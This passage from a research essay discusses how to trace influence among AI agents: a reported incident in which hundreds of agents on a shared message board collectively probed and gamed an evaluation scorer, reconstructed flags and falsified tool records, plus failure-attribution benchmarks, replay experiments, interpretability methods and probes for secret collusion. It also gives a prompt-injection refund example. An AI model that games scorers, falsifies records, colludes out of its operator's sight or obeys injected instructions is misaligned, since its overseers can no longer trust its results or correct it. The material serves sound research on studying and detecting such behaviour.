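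If that is right, a perfect message log would still leave out part of what the messages meant to their readers. To work around this, the investigators looked up each message in the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read it. On the final visit, they had a model do this for the most important messages and note what the agent had been doing at the time. This made it much clearer which project a message belonged to, but it also made their findings depend on another layer of AI summaries.

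### What the investigators could still establish

Despite these gaps, the main findings are fairly secure. The investigators could follow the growth of the board, date the main steps of the attack and identify several agents that coordinated the others. Of 533 agents already on the board when the attack began, over 90% soon joined the attack. Losing a tenth of the activity from the logs would not change that conclusion much.

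The investigators could sometimes follow an idea from one agent to another. On 10 July, an agent set up a separate inbox because the board had become too crowded. Other agents took up the idea, and some hours later one of them created its own inbox. Seven minutes after that, another agent looked at the new inbox, described the convention in its reasoning and copied it. A biologist with film of two fish rarely gets such direct evidence that one was imitating the other. But the investigators also found an unused mailbox that another agent had created on 9 July, and they believe the 10 July inbox was invented independently. Someone with only the message log could easily have concluded that the first mailbox started the practice.

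The motive for the attack is less certain. According to the investigators, the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked so that they could make a cheated result look legitimate. They did not need to steal the answers, because they had worked out within hours how to reconstruct the flag for any exercise.

An analysis agent read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and listed every reason it could find for each:

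| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the program they were meant to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The counts add up to 367, or nearly four reasons per agent. When the analysis agent had to choose one main reason, it chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two reasons were often hard to tell apart. They conclude only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by interest in the scorer.

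That wording seems about right. The labels rest on stated reasoning, which doesn't always give the real reason for an action. But the agents' behaviour also supports the labels, because an agent that can already reconstruct the flag has little to gain from stealing it. A replay in which the agents didn't believe the scorer was strict would be a better test, but it would require querying the model, which nobody could do.

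Claims that something never happened are weaker. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that sent an alert. If gaps fall at random and cover a tenth of the record, a single alert would have a 10% chance of being missing, and three unrelated alerts would have a 0.1% chance of all being missing. The larger risk is probably that the investigators overlook an event that is in the record. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool records, which were found only during the last visit. The investigators say they are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can examine by hand.

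### When people write the messages

At OpenAI, it was at least clear that the messages came from agents or from programs they had started. Researchers can't always assume this on open networks. Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents, opened in January 2026. People set up the agents, write files that describe their personalities and interests, and let them post. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) analyses 3.25 million posts and 17.7 million comments from Moltbook, about 300 times as many messages as on the OpenAI board. But it could use only the accounts' public activity, which doesn't include the agents' instructions, contexts or reasoning.

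It is also unclear who wrote the posts. The security company 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, reports that a person can get past the test meant to admit only agents and then post automatically through an agent's account. It found two spam campaigns that peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents that the site claimed to have. A flaw in the site also let people post as any agent. In Li's own data, 39% of the comments had no author name.

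Li tried to separate people from agents by the rhythm of their posts. Many Moltbook agents wake up on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so their posts should be evenly spaced. The measure is

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Li measured how irregularly each agent posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours give about 0.18, while gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours have the same average but give about 1.44. Li counted an agent as autonomous below 0.5 and as influenced by people above 1.0. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were counted as autonomous and 54.8% as influenced by people, with the rest in between.

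These percentages are rough at best, because an automatic program can post irregularly, and a person can write an agent's instructions and then leave it to post on schedule. Li's main check used a shutdown of about 44 hours, after which irregular posters returned first. Li explains that every agent's owner had to log it in again. This contradicts another explanation in the paper, that regular posters rose after the restart because scheduled agents did not need to be logged in again.

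Moltbook's own check can also wrongly flag an agent as a person. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes an account, eudaemon_0, that made 6,224 comments in eleven days. Some were more than 500 characters long and arrived within thousandths of a second of each other, faster than anyone could type. Moltbook still suspended the account temporarily because it had failed a test meant to catch people posing as agents.

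*Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) says it did not verify that the accounts were non-human. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) describes the population as exclusively autonomous agents, but attributes a daytime rise in activity to the people who start the agents' sessions.

For a study of influence, not having the human instructions may matter more than not knowing who typed the words. Suppose fifty agents post the same slogan in one afternoon. They may have copied it from one another, or one owner may have told all fifty to post it. The public log would look the same in both cases, and collecting more posts would not help tell them apart. The owner's instruction is a hidden state, as the term is used for animals, but unlike an animal's hidden state it exists as text on somebody's computer.

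### Who can see the records

Access to these records is very unequal. Customers of a closed model can't see its activations and often get only a summary of its reasoning, or none of it. Researchers can avoid these limits by using an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, but that doesn't let them study the closed models.

| Researcher | Messages | Instructions and context | Original reasoning | Activations |
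|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader of Moltbook | Public ones | No | No | No |
| Customer running agents on a closed model | Yes | Yes, except anything the company adds | Often not | No |
| Investigators at OpenAI | Nearly all on the main board | Most | Yes | Not for the main model |
| Someone running an open-weight model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks outside investigators need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, searches of the training data and the ability to run every model involved. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators had nearly complete transcripts and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model, and the agreed scope did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

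OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from omissions they mention, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objected to the terms and asked for the kind of access and editorial independence given to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Olah counted it as an advantage of artificial networks that colleagues elsewhere can study exactly the same one. Readers who doubt the motives that the investigators inferred can't study these agents that way, because they have neither the transcripts nor the model.

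## Whether a complete log shows which agent caused an outcome

If a group of agents leaves a complete and accurate trace, developers mostly consult it after something has gone wrong, to find out what to fix. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for the task of identifying, from the record of a failed run, which agent was responsible and at which step it made the decisive mistake. Several research groups have published scores on this task, which measure fairly directly how well causes can be identified from a log.

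### Naming the agent and the step

A failure often becomes visible some time after the mistake that caused it. In an example from *DeFA* (2026), a web-browsing agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and the resulting count appears at step 19. The people who labelled this run put the decisive mistake at step 16.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gave the definition of a decisive mistake that much later work uses. A mistake is decisive if the run would have succeeded after the agent's action at that step was corrected and the later steps followed from the correction. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. The paper's dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures and were unsure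 about 15 to 30% of their own labels. They read each log and judged what would have happened after a correction, without carrying out any corrections.

GPT-4o, the language model that made most of the attributions, scored poorly. It named the right agent in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole log at once, and the right step in 14.2% when it read one step at a time. Random guessing finds the right step 11.6% of the time, averaged over the same two kinds of system. But the logs contained only what the agents wrote, not the context each agent had, so some failures may have been impossible to explain from the logs.

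### What a fuller record adds

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a complete log shows which agent caused a failure. They estimate that at least 21% of the failures in the Who&When collection can't be reliably attributed from the agents' outputs alone. Their own collection, TraceElephant, has full traces of 220 failures from three systems. Captain-Agent assembles a new team for every task, and Magentic-One has fixed roles under a coordinator. SWE-Agent is a single agent that repairs software, but they count its planning and tool-using parts as separate agents. Each trace comes with a copy of the system that researchers can rerun.

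GPT-4o again identified which agent caused the outcome in the main tests. It could look up any step and had either the correct answer to the task or the results of the software tests.

| What GPT-4o could use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and a description of the task and system | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and the inputs to each step | 57% | 23% |
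| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Full trace and replay | 67% | 33% |

The full trace nearly doubled the share of steps identified correctly. The agents' inputs helped more than the description of the system, probably because they show whether an agent ignored a warning or never received it. When GPT-4o had the full trace but not the correct answer to the task, it identified the responsible agent in 59% of cases and the responsible step in 26%.

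Replay added little, about six more correctly identified steps in 220 failures, but Chen and colleagues used a weak form of it. GPT-4o proposed up to three suspicious steps and wrote what a correct output would have looked like. The software then reran the system up to each step, changed the input so that the agent would avoid the mistake, and checked the next three steps. This procedure couldn't find the decisive step if GPT-4o hadn't proposed it, and it didn't show whether the task would have succeeded. The researchers stopped after three steps because longer reruns add random variation, and because many failures come from the system's design, so correcting one step may not make the run succeed.

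GPT-4o dates from 2024. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 also did relatively well in the same study, but all of these models are now old. The table is therefore better evidence of the value of a fuller record than of what current models can do.

### Where people disagree about the same trace

The people who labelled TraceElephant also had the full traces, and at first they often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If each step counts as its own category, 0.64 means that two people picked the same step in roughly two thirds of cases. The labellers settled the uncertain cases by discussion.

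The errors can be roughly divided by cause. Missing data explains the gap between GPT-4o's 17% without the full trace and its 30% with it. Weak analysis probably explains much of the gap between 30% and the two thirds on which people agreed. The remaining third may include oversights, but also cases in which people knew the same facts and meant different things by "responsible".

Suppose agent A gives a wrong date, and agent V, whose job is to check A's facts, lets it pass. Correcting either mistake would have saved the run. Under the definition in Who&When, A is responsible because its mistake came first. Chen and colleagues instead look for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, which makes V responsible because V could still have caught the error. Both verdicts fit the same causal facts, and nothing in the log favours either.

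Other studies make such choices too. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges that several steps may meet the definition and uses the earliest to match the benchmark. *VerifyMAS* (2026) instructs the model to leave out agents that only followed a faulty agent's orders, unless their own actions contributed. These rules are reasonable for deciding what to repair, but someone has to choose them before reading the log.

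Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, had three experts mark every step that they thought had contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that anyone marked, only 16% were marked by all three experts, 28% by two, and 56% by just one. The paper attributes the disagreement to different ideas of a good strategy. For example, one expert may expect an agent to search the web first, while another is happy for it to start by writing code. I think that can't be the whole explanation, since people who may mark as many steps as they like will also differ over minor faults and miss things in long logs.

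*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports much better agreement on some tasks. When three people looked for the critical mistake in customer-service runs that averaged 29 steps, their agreement was 0.91 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure similar to alpha. On software repairs that averaged 120 steps, it was 0.67. Disagreement can still distort a benchmark. *DoVer* (2025) re-examined the labels in Who&When and found that uncertain labels were a major reason for the models' apparent errors.

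### What newer scores measure

Scores on Who&When have risen since 2025. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that the best published methods find 52% of the decisive steps in automatically assembled teams and 28% in Magentic-One, up from the original 25.5% and 8.8%.

A successor, Who&When Pro, uses failures with known causes instead of relying on opinion about what caused them. According to *ReCast* (2026), the developers inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. They collected 12,326 failures this way.

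The inserted errors can leave traces. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied 311 of these runs, in which an agent plays a text game for 30 steps. GPT-4.1 found the error in 59% of them, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57% and o3 in 56%. A simple classifier that scored the words of each step separately found it in all 311. Because this classifier never compares two steps, it can't detect that an agent claims to hold a book that it failed to find earlier, so it must have learned what an inserted error looks like.

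In 310 of the 311 runs, the agent's stated reasoning stopped right after the inserted error, which gave another, cruder clue to the error's location. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers filled in plausible reasoning after the error. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-4.1 fell by at most 9 points, so their lower scores probably reflect more genuine checking. In another benchmark, with 55 failures that agents had produced by themselves, GPT-4.1 found the first faulty turn in 54.5% of cases and a similar word-based classifier found it in 20%.

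Naagarajan and Streif found that an even simpler shortcut, always naming the last step, was right 67 to 96% of the time on three sets of runs where an agent serves a simulated airline or shop customer. Most of the agents' failures were omissions, in which the agent gave up although it could still have completed the task. By convention, an omission is labelled at the point where the agent gave up.

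For these runs, the researchers checked whether any step had made success impossible by testing, after each change the agent made to the database, whether the correct actions could still produce the intended result. Only 66 of 596 failures by one small model contained such a step. The share ranged from 0% for one model on airline tasks to 87% for GPT-4.1 on telephone-service tasks. In the other failures, the complete record shows that the agent never did what it should have done, so there was no single step that ruined the run.

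### Influence measured as information

Someone who studies groups may have no failure to explain and may only want to know how much one agent influences another on average. Researchers who study animals and other complex systems sometimes use transfer entropy for this, a measure that Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000. *Hidden Structures of Information Transport Underlying Spiral Wave Dynamics* (2016) describes it as the reduction in uncertainty about one series of events that comes from knowing another. In its simplest form it is

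T(X→Y) = Σ p(*y*′, *y*, *x*) log₂ [ p(*y*′ | *y*, *x*) / p(*y*′ | *y*) ]

Here *x* and *y* are the current values of X and Y, *y*′ is the next value of Y, and the sum runs over all their combinations. The fraction compares predictions of Y with and without X, as Granger causality does, but transfer entropy assumes no particular model and is measured in bits. If X tosses a fair coin and Y always copies the last toss, the fraction is 1 / 0.5 = 2, and the transfer entropy is 1 bit.

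Inferences about which agent caused an outcome can be wrong even with a complete log. For example, agents A and B each vote yes or no at random in every round, and agent C then reports whether their votes matched.

| A's vote | B's vote | C's next message |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Same |
| Yes | No | Different |
| No | Yes | Different |
| No | No | Same |

C writes "same" half the time whether A votes yes or no, so knowing A's vote doesn't improve the prediction. The fraction is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, its logarithm is zero, and T(A→C) is therefore zero. T(B→C) is zero for the same reason. Yet C's message would have changed in every round if A had voted the other way.

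Including B's vote in both predictions, the obvious remedy, gives a total of 2 bits, although C's message contains only 1. A's vote provides 1 bit about the message once B's is known, and B's vote provides 1 bit once A's is known. The influence belongs to the two votes together and can't be divided between A and B.

*Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) makes the general argument that transfer entropy can assign to one source an influence that has no single source, so it may overestimate flow in some cases and underestimate influence in others. The objection doesn't rule out every use of transfer entropy. *Inter-Scale Information Flow as a Surrogate for Downward Causation* (2017) compares it with a modified version to detect joint effects. The spiral-wave study argues that its equations avoid the problem, but researchers who study language-model agents have no such equations.

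Transfer entropy is also zero when the source never varies. Suppose A writes "run the tests" in every round and C always runs them. C may be following A's instruction, or it may run the tests regardless, and the log is the same in both cases. To estimate transfer entropy, the researcher also has to sort the messages into categories. With ten categories there are 1,000 combinations of *y*′, *y* and *x*, and a conversation of 30 messages is too short to estimate their probabilities reliably.

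Running the same task many times provides more data. Chen and colleagues mention FAMAS, a method that repeats a failed task and uses a debugging technique called spectrum analysis to find actions that are more common in failed runs than in successful ones. They couldn't reproduce its published results. Even if FAMAS works as reported, an action can accompany failure without causing it. For example, an agent might write an apology whenever it is about to give up.

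### Replay as an experiment

A researcher who has the full trace and the agent's model can restore the agent's context at any step, change one thing and let the agent continue. This replay can show what the agent would have done after the change, which many attribution methods only estimate. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), for example, a model reads the log and judges whether a correction would have made the run succeed, but nobody runs the corrected version.

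*Bridge Evidence* (2026) does this with an agent that searches for documents. The software deletes one of the ten documents in a search result and reruns the agent from that step, so both runs are identical up to the deletion. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a method for groups of agents called C3, which fixes the conversation up to a certain point, samples alternative messages from one agent and compares how well the group does afterwards.

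In the calendar example, a researcher would restore agent B's context just before it started the repair and sample B's next action many times, with A's message and without it. Suppose B starts the repair in 90 of 100 runs with the message and in 84 of 100 without it. The difference is 6 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 100 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 100) ≈ 0.047.

The 95% confidence interval runs from −3 to +15 points, so the message may have had no effect. With 1,000 runs of each kind and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to 3 to 9 points. The message would then have a small effect, and B's instructions or its failed test would usually have been enough to produce the outcome without it.

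### Finding the step that mattered

When an agent continues freely after a change, every later choice is sampled again too. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, points out that this can make an irrelevant step look important. In one of his examples, a customer slips a support agent an instruction to ignore its rules and pay a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Suppose that the agent falls for the trick in 30% of attempts and that the payment always follows from the decision:

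| First step that the agent does again | Reruns that end in a wrong refund |
|---|---|
| Looking up the order | 30% |
| Deciding to refund | 30% |
| Issuing the refund | 100% |
| Writing the confirmation | 100% |

Rerunning from the order lookup gives the agent another chance to decide, so the lookup seems to matter as much as the decision. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a new attempt still changes the outcome, which here is the decision. For agents A and V, this rule would usually pick V, which had the last chance to catch the wrong date, whereas the Who&When definition picks A. A replay can show what each correction would have changed, but when several corrections would have worked, people still have to agree on which one determines the responsible agent.

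If a failure requires two mistakes together, testing them one at a time overstates their combined effect. Suppose each mistake recurs in 30% of new attempts. Rerunning one step while the other stays wrong lowers the failure rate from 100% to 30%, an effect of 70 points. The two effects add up to 140 points, but rerunning both steps lowers the failure rate by only 91 points, to 9%. The Shapley value averages a step's effect when it is rerun first (70 points) and second (21 points), which gives each step 45.5 points. Shah's software came close in a test of this kind, with 44 and 45. He validated the method only on artificial systems with known answers, so its accuracy on real agents is uncertain.

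### Whether the message mattered in one particular run

An average over many runs doesn't show whether A's message made the difference in the original run. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) approaches this question by changing the instructions while reusing the model's original random numbers, but the answer can then depend on an irrelevant detail of the software.

Suppose B chooses between "repair" and "wait", and the probability of "repair" is 0.7 with A's message and 0.4 without it. The recorded random number was 0.2, and B chose "repair". If the program always lists "repair" first, it selects "repair" whenever the random number is below that option's probability. Since 0.2 is below 0.4, B would have chosen "repair" without the message too. If the program lists the more likely option first, then without the message "wait" comes first, with a probability of 0.6, and 0.2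 selects "wait". Whether the message changed B's choice therefore depends on how the program orders the options, even when the model, the probabilities and the random number are the same. The probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4 don't depend on that order, so they are a better measure of A's influence.

### Computers and services that don't repeat themselves

Rounding differences can also change the result of a rerun. Shah reports how often an unchanged replay leads to the same action. He found that a model running alone on a local computer with fixed random numbers repeated itself exactly. On a shared server, a researcher can alternate between the changed and unchanged versions so that busy hours affect both equally.

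Reruns are harder when agents use outside services. The log contains the results of B's searches, but without A's message B might search for something else, and the log has no result for that. The researcher then needs a saved copy of the service or a program that imitates it. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* uses a model of the environment and has to infer the environment's random variation from the trace, so an error in that model can carry over into the answer. Shah excludes tools with real side effects, since a rerun could pay a second refund. Replaying July's attack on Hugging Face would require a convincing imitation of Hugging Face, even if OpenAI made the encrypted model available again.

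### Playback and robots

Biologists do similar experiments with live animals. In a playback experiment, they hide a loudspeaker and play a recorded call, such as an alarm call when no predator is near, then watch whether the animals flee. The recording can't respond to what the animals do, but a robot companion can, so the encounter can develop.

Researchers can run either kind of experiment with agents. If they change A's message, keep everyone else's messages as recorded and sample only C's reply, they measure A's direct effect on C, as in a playback. If they let all the agents continue after the change, they also measure any effect that reaches C through B, as in an encounter with a robot. Comparing the two results can show whether C was responding to A directly or only to B. Film of the three turning fish left the same question open about the last fish.

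In playback experiments, biologists use several recordings of the same kind of call, because animals may respond to a peculiarity of one recording. In a replay, researchers should likewise try several wordings of A's message, in case B is reacting to a single phrase. They also need to keep the conversation plausible. If they delete A's message but leave a later one in which C thanks A for it, B may respond to the inconsistency, and the result would reveal little about A's influence.

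## Whether activations can be read as an agent's internal states

A replay without A's message can show whether agent B would still have repaired the calendar program, but not what happened inside B when it read the message. B's activations might show that. If researchers could tell from activations which of several reasons an agent was acting on, one recording could answer questions that otherwise take hundreds of reruns. But activations are unlabeled numbers, so researchers first have to work out what they mean about the agent.

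### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe learns from labelled examples. Take agent E, which wrote "I agree" after reading both the test results and four approving votes. A researcher could collect a thousand episodes like this one and use replays with failing tests to sort the agents into those that relied on the tests and those that didn't. The researcher then takes the activations *h* from the original runs, at one layer and at the token just before the answer, and fits the coefficients *w* that best separate the two groups:

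score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ

A high score in a new episode means that the activations resemble those of agents that relied on the tests. The coefficients also define a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far the activations extend along it.

The researcher has to assume that the labels are right, that the property varies roughly along a straight line in the activations, and that the groups don't differ in some other way that the probe could use instead. Researchers usually check the probe by scoring episodes that weren't in its training data. A good score shows that the activations contain information that correlates with the label, but the model may not use that information. To test whether it does, researchers add the probe's direction to the activations while the model runs, which is called steering, or erase it, and see whether the agent behaves differently.

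A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions *d* and rebuilds each vector of activations from a few of them:

*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*d*ₘ, where most of the *a*'s are zero

Training keeps both the error in the rebuilt vector and the sum of the *a*'s small. The output is a list of active directions, called features, and their strengths. To name a feature, a person or another language model looks at the texts in which it is strongest and guesses what they have in common. The method assumes that activations are sums of a few meaningful parts, and that a name that fits the strongest examples also fits the weaker ones.

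The same vector can often be split into features in several ways. If the dictionary contains the directions north, east and north-east, a vector that points north-east could consist of one feature or two. Training favours the single feature, because 1.41 units of north-east give the same vector as one unit of north and one of east, which add up to 2. But the rebuilt vector is identical either way, so it can't show whether the model treats north-east as one thing or as a combination.

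Researchers therefore also strengthen or remove features to see how the output changes. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments on artificial languages in which some features matched recognisable properties of the input but had little effect on the model's computation. The features also depended heavily on how the researchers set up the training.

### Descriptions in ordinary language

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe activations in sentences. The method uses two copies of the model under study. One receives a vector of activations in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other gets only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. Anthropic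 explains that the descriptions can't be graded directly because nobody knows what an activation encodes.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt vectors) / (average squared distance of the originals from their mean)

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0 for a program that always guesses the mean vector and 1 for perfect reconstruction. The versions in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8. A researcher using the method has to assume that a text good enough to rebuild a vector also describes what the vector represents. Training doesn't guarantee this, because the two copies could develop a private code. To test for such a code, the study's researchers reworded the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning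 of the words.

The descriptions nevertheless contain many false claims, and training didn't make them rarer. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the description named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims about general themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred over neighbouring tokens were more often true. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could establish these patterns only for claims about the text, and a researcher who studies agents needs claims about the model's reasons, which can't be checked directly.

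The descriptions can sometimes be checked indirectly. In one test, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a calculating tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the tool's result. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. A separate analysis with sparse-autoencoder features supported this. Features for a number ending in 91 were active before the tool ran and influenced the answer more strongly than the tool's output did. Similarly, we want to know which of two sources agent E used.

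Researchers can also edit a description and use the change to steer the model. In one test, they asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description, converted both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations at one token. This increased the share of odd answers more than adding a random vector did. The edit didn't mention odd answers, so the description had probably captured something about the reward that the model was using. In another test, steering changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" only about half the time.

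The most convincing check came from the training data rather than the model itself. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples contained questions that had been translated into English and answers that had not, and they found such examples.

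### The Jacobian lens and J-space

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for the words that a vector of activations tends to make the model write, either immediately or later. If someone slightly changes one number in a middle layer, the numbers in the last layer also change, at that token and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of all these effects. For the example model with 8,192 numbers per layer, it has about 67 million entries. Gurnee and colleagues average it over token positions and 1,000 texts:

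*J* = average of (change in the last layer / change in the middle layer)

The method reads a vector *h* by multiplying it by *J* and applying the model's own final step, which turns the last layer into a score for every token. This gives a ranked list of words. Averaging is meant to pick out words that the vector makes the model more likely to say across contexts. The method assumes that small effects add up in proportion, that one average suits most contexts, and that the concept has a single-token name.

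In one example, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. As it copied, the lens returned "nine" at middle layers and "seven" at later ones. Neither number appeared in the model's text, so a message log couldn't have contained this calculation.

To check the lens, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens returned "soccer". When they replaced the soccer direction with the one for rugby, the model answered "rugby". In a larger test with other categories, the item they swapped in was among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

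Gurnee and colleagues also split the model's vectors for various concepts into a part that a few lens directions could express and a remainder. The lens part typically contained only 6 to 7% of the variance, but swapping it alone succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder at the same strength. They use the name "J-space" for the part of the activations that a few lens directions can express. The J-space seems to hold most of what the model can report about itself, although it never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

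The "global workspace" in the title comes from a theory of how information becomes conscious in the brain. Gurnee and colleagues compare the model with the brain only in function and take no position on whether a model experiences anything. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the theory's developers, comment on the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They had discussed the work with one of its authors before it was finished, and it changed partly in response to their questions. Outside Anthropic, Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

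A model may be using information even if the word for it doesn't appear in the lens. In another experiment, the model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When asked what word came next, it answered with an adjective, but "adjective" didn't appear in the lens. "Adjective" did appear when the model was asked what part of speech came next. An agent might likewise follow the majority automatically without "majority" appearing in the lens.

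The lens also returns separate words without the relations between them. If it returned "A", "B" and "trust", a researcher wouldn't know who trusted whom. Some of its lists make no sense to people, and in roughly the first third of the layers most lists are noise.

### What AUROC measures

Probes for collusion have been tested more thoroughly against rival interpretations than most readings of activations. Collusion here means that some agents in a group secretly work together towards a result the operator hasn't approved.

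The tests use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three colluders score 5, 4 and 2, and three honest agents score 3, 1 and 1. The colluder scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a colluder and an honest agent, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

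A score for how well a measurement separates two groups depends on both groups. A thermometer separates people with flu from healthy people very well, but it can't separate flu from other illnesses that cause a fever. The second comparison shows that the thermometer measures fever rather than flu.

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) introduces NARCBench, a set of tests. In its main task, a committee of agents discusses a case. In some runs, part of the committee has secret instructions to push for a particular option. A probe scores each agent, and a formula combines the scores. The researchers fitted the probes to committees and then applied them to a card game with hidden signals. The best formula for each of four models reached an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00.

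### Whether the probes detect a decision to collude

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, point out that all of the colluders in such tests, and none of the honest agents, had been instructed to collude. A probe could therefore score perfectly by detecting the instruction, without detecting whether the agent had decided to follow it.

They built a new set of episodes to separate the two. Groups of three to eight agents, all copies of the open-weight model Qwen3-14B, discussed a case in public for four rounds and then voted between two options. The colluders received a private instruction to steer the group towards the option that the evidence didn't support, and they could usually discuss it in a private channel. The refusers received the same instruction plus a sentence saying that they had decided not to go along. A third set of agents received the instruction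 plus the sentence "whether you go along is your decision", and 1,802 of them went along while 560 refused.

Mohsin and Rahman trained one probe by the published method, with colluders and honest agents only. They trained another that also had refusers among its negative examples, and a third only on the free choices. All the results below are from before the vote:

| Groups compared | Published method | Trained with refusers | Trained on free choices |
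|---|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers, full context | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders and refusers, instruction and private messages removed | Not reported | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents that chose to join and agents that chose not to | Not reported | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The published method did no better than chance at telling colluders from refusers, so it had mainly learned to detect the instruction. A second published detector, which Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt because its code isn't available, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

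The probe trained with refusers appears to solve the problem, but it could just be detecting the sentence that told them to refuse. To test this, the researchers deleted the instruction and the private messages from the context and recomputed the activations for the same public messages. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. In repeats with two other models and a second task, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80, so the instruction accounts for most but not all of the signal. Activations without the instruction are also unlike any in the probe's training data, which may explain part of the fall.

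The probe trained on free choices couldn't rely on the instruction, because every agent in its training data had received it. It scored 0.73 with the instruction removed, which is the best evidence that the activations also reflect something about the decision. But with the instruction and private messages gone from the context, any remaining difference between the two groups must come from the public discussion, mainly from what the agents themselves wrote. The probe therefore detected traces that the decision left in the agents' public messages.

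The 0.98 needs a similar qualification, because an agent's context usually included its own private reply, in which it might already have agreed to collude. The probe may partly be detecting a decision the agent has put into words. Its worst false alarms came from honest agents that coordinated in private, and Mohsin and Rahman conclude that it responds to private agreement more than to secret intent.

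An agent may also not have made a decision before it writes anything. If two copies of a model with exactly the same context make different choices, the difference comes only from sampling. Activations from before the agent writes could at most show that it was likely to join. They might still differ usefully between agents with different cases or colleagues.

Erasing a probe's direction from the colluders' activations reduced successful collusion from 41% to 26% of attempts, while erasing a random direction had no such effect. Adding the direction to refusers' activations didn't make them collude. The model therefore seems to use whatever the direction represents, but the direction alone isn't enough to cause collusion. Mohsin and Rahman suggest it represents a goal the agent has and hasn't refused. They call this an interpretation they didn't test directly.

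### When the probes tell a researcher something new

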